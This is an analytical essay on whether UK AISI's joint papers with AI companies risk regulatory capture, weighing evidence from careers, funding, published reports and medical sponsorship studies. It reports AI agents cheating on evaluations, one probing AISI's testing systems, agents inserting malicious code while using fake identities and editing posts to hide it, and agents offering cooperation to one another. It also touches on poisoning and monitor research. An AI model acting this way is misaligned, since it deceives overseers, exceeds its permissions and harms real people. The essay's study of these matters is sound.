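Suppose 800 of 1,200 studies are favourable, and each favourable study has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about 40 of the 800 will be wrong and the majority is safe. But errors can have a common cause. Suppose instead there is a 20 per cent chance that a faulty laboratory test has spoiled a random 200 of the favourable studies. Each favourable study still has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong (20 per cent of one quarter), but there is now a 20 per cent chance that the majority disappears.

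A condition that allows only small changes in conditional probabilities does not cover this case, because once a few studies have failed due to the faulty test, the others become much more likely to fail too. A dishonest estimator could use such linked errors to defeat a sound argument while keeping each probability nearly right. The prover can dispute only one claim's probability at a time, so it would find little to challenge. The corrected definition requires the argument to withstand linked errors as well.

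The three university researchers, one from the University of California, Berkeley, and two from the University of Texas at Austin, had all the evidence that AISI and Google DeepMind had. They could find and repair the mistake without a company's model, private data or processor time. Anyone who doubts a proof can look for a false step in it, and others can check the objection against the same text.

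A mistake in the poisoning study could be much harder to find. For example, readers could not tell from the paper if the program that measured perplexity had a bug. They could run similar experiments and find that the results contradict the paper, but they would then have to persuade someone with the original files to look for the cause. That person might need the company's permission to share the answer, depending on the terms of the collaboration.

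Proofs have limits too. The corrected debate paper came out 13 months after the first version, so an error can remain in a public paper for a long time, especially if few people have the expertise to check it. The theorem also assumes that the human judge's answers are correct and that training can produce debaters who play the game well. Researchers can test those assumptions only by experiment, and if they use a company's unreleased models, outsiders will again depend on what the company lets them see.

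## Whether joint work changes what the institute says about companies

Readers of the debate paper could find its mistake because they had the whole proof in front of them. They could not have found a criticism that AISI had toned down before release, or a subject it had decided to leave alone. AISI's closeness to the companies could lead to either. Set out as an argument, the worry has three steps:

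1. AISI needs the companies' goodwill, because it cannot make them share unreleased models.
2. Joint papers increase this need by adding shared projects that a company can end, and they reward staff who stay on good terms with company researchers.
3. People who need a company's goodwill criticise it less, or avoid subjects that might annoy it.

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body that should watch over an industry comes to serve it. AISI is not a regulator, but the same thing could happen to it without anyone acting dishonestly. A researcher may find it easier to phrase a result mildly when the people who built the model are co-authors on the next paper.

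### Who depends on whom

Few people dispute that AISI needs companies' goodwill. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rated AISI and five other ways of governing AI on six criteria, from "strong" to "failing". AISI's only "failing" mark was for the power to correct or stop a dangerous system, because companies can withdraw their cooperation at any time. Rost rated its accountability "adequate", the second-best mark, and credited its published reports and open software. But if a company refuses to give AISI a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. Rost adds that AISI's independence has been questioned during parliamentary scrutiny. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgement.

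*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) extends the criticism to all independent testing, which relies on the goodwill of a few companies and is therefore exposed to capture by them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) says AISI had earned enough trust to test models before release, a degree of access no other independent body had achieved. It also reports a warning from 2024 scholarship that such closeness risks capture and weakens the appetite for tougher enforcement.

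These criticisms concern access for testing, and there is little separate evidence that joint papers make AISI more dependent. Google DeepMind let AISI test its models well before the two published a paper together, and the four joint papers barely relied on unreleased models. A company that wanted to punish AISI could do more harm by withholding its next model, as AISI learned in September 2026, than by leaving a joint project.

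AISI also helps the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, which the developers might otherwise have learned about from attackers. A company that stopped working with AISI would lose that help, although it could buy some of it elsewhere.

### Where the authors came from and went

Joint papers could influence individual researchers even if they have little effect on AISI's access. AISI pays less than the private sector, so a researcher who may want a better-paid job later has a reason to impress the company staff they work with.

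Geoffrey Irving's move does not fit this story well. He came to AISI from industry, arguing in *Why I joined AISI* that coordination was important and short of resources. He has since co-founded Resolution, which is now his listed affiliation on the debate paper. Resolution first launched as Sequent. According to the launch announcement, two other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from AISI's Alignment Team, and more of the team's researchers were joining.

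Resolution is not a frontier developer. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, that philanthropic organisation is its only initial funder, and $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and computing needs. The full grant is about £120 million, nearly two years of AISI's budget. Resolution describes the developers as building something dangerous very fast, and wants to give more rigorous research a fairer chance against them. It expects the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock-market listing to bring new money into AI safety, and plans to raise larger sums from various sources, so some of its future funding may come from company wealth.

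Tomek Korbak's career fits the worry better. *Tomek Korbak*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, lists work on honesty training at Anthropic, then on AI control at AISI, then on monitoring AI agents at OpenAI. The OpenAI job is close to the subject of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which Korbak wrote at AISI with co-authors who included six OpenAI employees. Specialists in monitoring have few possible employers, and OpenAI's critics can quote the paper against the company. Both facts make it less likely that the job was a reward, though a sceptic could still see it as one.

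Others took different routes. Joseph Bloom, who also co-wrote the monitorability paper at AISI, was still publishing with AISI in December 2026. Tom Reed, who mostly tested unreleased models at AISI, went to the think tank GovAI and then became a podcast host at 80,000 Hours. These are too few careers to establish a pattern, but AISI could help show whether there is one by publishing how many of its researchers come from frontier developers and how many leave for them.

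The British government has already faced a clearer conflict of interest at another public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. Its chair, Matt Clifford, resigned days after announcing a full-time job at Anthropic, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. A parliamentary committee welcomed the resignation but asked to see the government's conflict-of-interest assessments, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Paul Christiano, a former senior adviser at CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). Neither case involved a joint paper, but both show close ties between public bodies and the companies.

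### Company money in the research fund

ARIA and Anthropic support the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI launched in July 2025. It pays outside researchers to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The fund started with more than £15 million from backers that included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, according to the UK government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That brought the total to £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth. The announcement doesn't list separate amounts for Microsoft, Anthropic or Amazon.

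The fund has some protection against influence from its donors. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says that more than 800 applicants competed in the first round. AISI shortlisted 101, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money does not influence this process and only lets the fund support more of the projects already vetted. This is plausible, because the applications had been submitted before OpenAI's contribution was announced. The money also goes to outside researchers, so AISI's own staff do not depend on it for their salaries.

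The advisory board is a weaker point. The Alignment Project says that its advisers will guide its "direction and research focus". One adviser, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety and security committee. Another, Sydney Levine, is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. The fund's website and the government's announcement both mention Levine's link to Google DeepMind, but they describe Kolter only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. There is no sign that Kolter affected any award, but the government could easily have disclosed the OpenAI role.

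The fund gives the companies little influence over AISI at present. The Alignment Project has closed to applications and was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise AISI against becoming a research funder because they think it would overstretch its technical staff. Reliance on company donors would be another reason for caution if AISI started a new fund.

### Bad news about partners

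If closeness made AISI protect its partners, it should publish little that embarrasses them. Two reports from the summer of 2026 count against this.

In July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated computer system. AISI defined cheating as any action that broke the rules or went outside the task to reach the goal by a shortcut, such as searching the internet for the solution. A separate language model read the full record of each run and flagged such attempts. It may have missed some, so the results are lower bounds. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates for 475 runs of each model.

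| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

The models cheated without being prompted to. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, fewer than half of their answers described the cheating as wrong.

A suspicious reader could still see tact in two omissions. In the most striking case, a model given a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. AISI described the attempt but did not name the model. It also did not point out that all three OpenAI models cheated more often than both Anthropic models. The combined rates were 12.7 per cent for OpenAI and 8.4 per cent for Anthropic, a gap that chance would rarely produce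 if the runs were independent. AISI may have had good reasons for leaving this comparison out, since all the figures come from one set of tasks and the purpose was not to rank companies.

In August, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed a more serious finding, that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during a hacking exercise. AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, with internet access and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. The actions occurred in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

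In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Another agent left messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, which makes the comparison between the two models less reliable.

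AISI named both companies, as did press reports such as Dunton (2026), *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. The two reports make it hard to believe that AISI hides all bad news about its partners, but they are weaker evidence that it doesn't soften such news in subtler ways. AISI could hardly have kept the late July incident quiet, because the agents had acted in public on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and people outside AISI had seen the malicious code. OpenAI and Anthropic had also recently reported incidents of their own, so naming them was less of a shock.

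AISI also accepted some of the blame. It admitted that some of its tasks were set up wrongly, that it had not reconsidered open internet access as models improved, and that it had no live monitoring built for the exercise. This was fair, and not every qualification should be read as a favour to Anthropic. AISI planned an independent review by METR, which would be a useful check on AISI, although METR relies on Anthropic for access.

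AISI has also criticised its own field. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an AISI report in which the institute found that many tests for "scheming" (a model secretly working against its users or developers) relied on anecdotes and lacked scientific rigour. This shows independence from fellow safety researchers more than from companies, because a report that a company's model schemes is easier to dismiss if such tests are unreliable.

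### What stays unpublished

Readers cannot tell from AISI's published criticism how much it held back. Suppose it made ten damaging findings in a year. It could cite the published ones as proof of its independence whether it had published all ten or only the two that were impossible to hide. Readers would need to know the total to tell these cases apart, and AISI says it publishes only some of its results.

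Avoided subjects are even harder to detect, and the companies don't cause every gap. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it took bias and discrimination out of the institute's scope, as Rost notes. A critic who saw only the list of papers might wrongly blame the developers for a decision that ministers made.

### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have measured a similar problem for decades by comparing studies that companies sponsor with studies that they do not. The standard reference is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues. They combined 75 papers, each of which had already made such a comparison for drugs or medical devices. These covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The main measure was the risk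 ratio:

risk ratio = (share of sponsored studies with an outcome) / (share of other studies with that outcome).

A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
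| Conclusions agree with results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

For example, if 60 per cent of the other studies found a drug effective, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 per cent of the sponsored studies did. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The figure for harms is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

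Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment, so poor technique did not explain the difference. *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* explains that sponsors can still influence a sound trial by, for example, comparing their drug with a weak alternative or reporting only the favourable outcomes.

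The pattern has exceptions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reviewed animal experiments on cholesterol-lowering drugs and found larger effects in the studies without company money. Even so, 18 of 19 company-sponsored studies reached conclusions favouring the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others.

The closest medical evidence on co-authorship, as distinct from sponsorship, comes from *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023), which examined 600 influential trials, 409 of them with industry funding. Among the industry-funded trials, the conclusions favoured the sponsor's treatment in 91.5 per cent of those with an industry author and 78.8 per cent of those without one. The gap was similar between trials funded by industry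 alone (92.1 per cent) and those with mixed funding (80.2 per cent). The two comparisons overlap, because nearly all the trials funded by industry alone also had an industry author. Companies may also assign their own staff to the products they expect to succeed. The figures therefore do not show that adding a company author changes a conclusion.

Applying findings about drug trials to AISI is an even bigger leap. A drug company typically pays for the trial, often owns the data and sells the treatment being tested. In a joint paper, the government pays AISI's staff, and the research may not test the partner's product. The poisoning study did not test Claude, for instance, though the prompt-injection contest did rank its partners' models. A favourable result is also easier to define for a drug than for a joint paper, since a finding that attackers can poison training data is bad news for every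 developer.

In one respect, AISI is in a worse position than a university that runs a sponsored trial, because the university can find another sponsor, while only Anthropic can give AISI the next Claude model before its release. The ratios from medicine therefore can't serve as estimates for AISI, where the effect could be smaller or larger, but they can suggest where softening might appear. In sponsored trials, the conclusions matched the results less often than in other trials, so softening at AISI might appear in the wording of its conclusions as well as in its data.

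### What AISI gets in return

Defenders of close cooperation can reply that if AISI kept away from the companies, the public might get less evidence rather than more independent evidence. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that only the developers hold reports of safety incidents and the results of internal tests. University researchers who do get access often need the company's approval to publish.

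UK AISI says close collaboration with companies is one of the resources that let it move fast. Cooperation has given it access that outsiders rarely get. For example, in July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally. Joint papers also draw on the companies' engineering knowledge.

There is good evidence that companies act on AISI's safeguard testing. AISI cites accounts by Anthropic and OpenAI of working with AISI and CAISI to find and fix vulnerabilities. The companies have an interest in appearing cooperative, but they had little reason to invent flaws in their own products. However, this testing did not require a joint paper.

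Joint papers that changed what a company does are harder to find. Companies in the contest received attacks that they could use to fix their models, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to study monitorability and poisoning. But no developer appears to have said publicly that it trained or released a model differently because of a joint paper, though companies may have made changes without announcing them.

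### A test that someone could run

An outside group could test for softening by comparing three groups of AISI's papers: those with company co-authors, those on company models without company co-authors, and those that involve no company, such as *Deep Ignorance*. AISI needs companies' goodwill for the first two groups, but only the first involves co-authorship, so the comparison would help to separate the effect of co-authorship from the effect of needing goodwill.

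Counting critical papers would not be enough, because joint papers cover different subjects. It would be better to measure the gap between results and conclusions within each paper. An assistant would remove the authors' names, employers and acknowledgements. One set of readers would see only the methods and results, and rate how serious the findings were for the companies. Another set would see only the abstract and conclusions, and use the same scale. The score would be

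softening = (seriousness of the results) − (seriousness of the conclusions).

If co-authorship softens papers, this score should be higher on average for papers with company authors. The group should register its method in advance and ask readers to guess who wrote each paper, because some would recognise famous studies.

The main obstacle is the number of papers. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each group needs about

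n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Suppose half of AISI's other papers reached conclusions that suited the companies, and co-authorship multiplied that share by Cochrane's ratio of 1.34, to 67 per cent. The test would need about 128 papers in each group to detect the difference, and AISI has four joint papers. Scoring each paper on a scale would reduce the number needed, but detecting even a very large effect, of one standard deviation, would take about 16 papers per group. The test would therefore have to include papers from CAISI, METR and similar organisations, and its result would apply more to public and nonprofit research in general than to AISI.

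AISI's papers include one close pair, the joint 2025 paper on monitorability and AISI's December 2026 report on the same subject. The later report is more pessimistic, but the models had changed by then, so the difference in tone is weak evidence that joint work affects what AISI says. A fairer comparison would need two papers on the same evidence, written at about the same time.

Comparing published papers cannot reveal studies that AISI abandoned or never began. Medical researchers address part of this problem by recording trials in public registries before the results are known. AISI could record each study's question and starting date in the same way, along with any company's refusal to provide a model. It could keep sensitive titles confidential and still publish how many studies it started, stopped and released each year.
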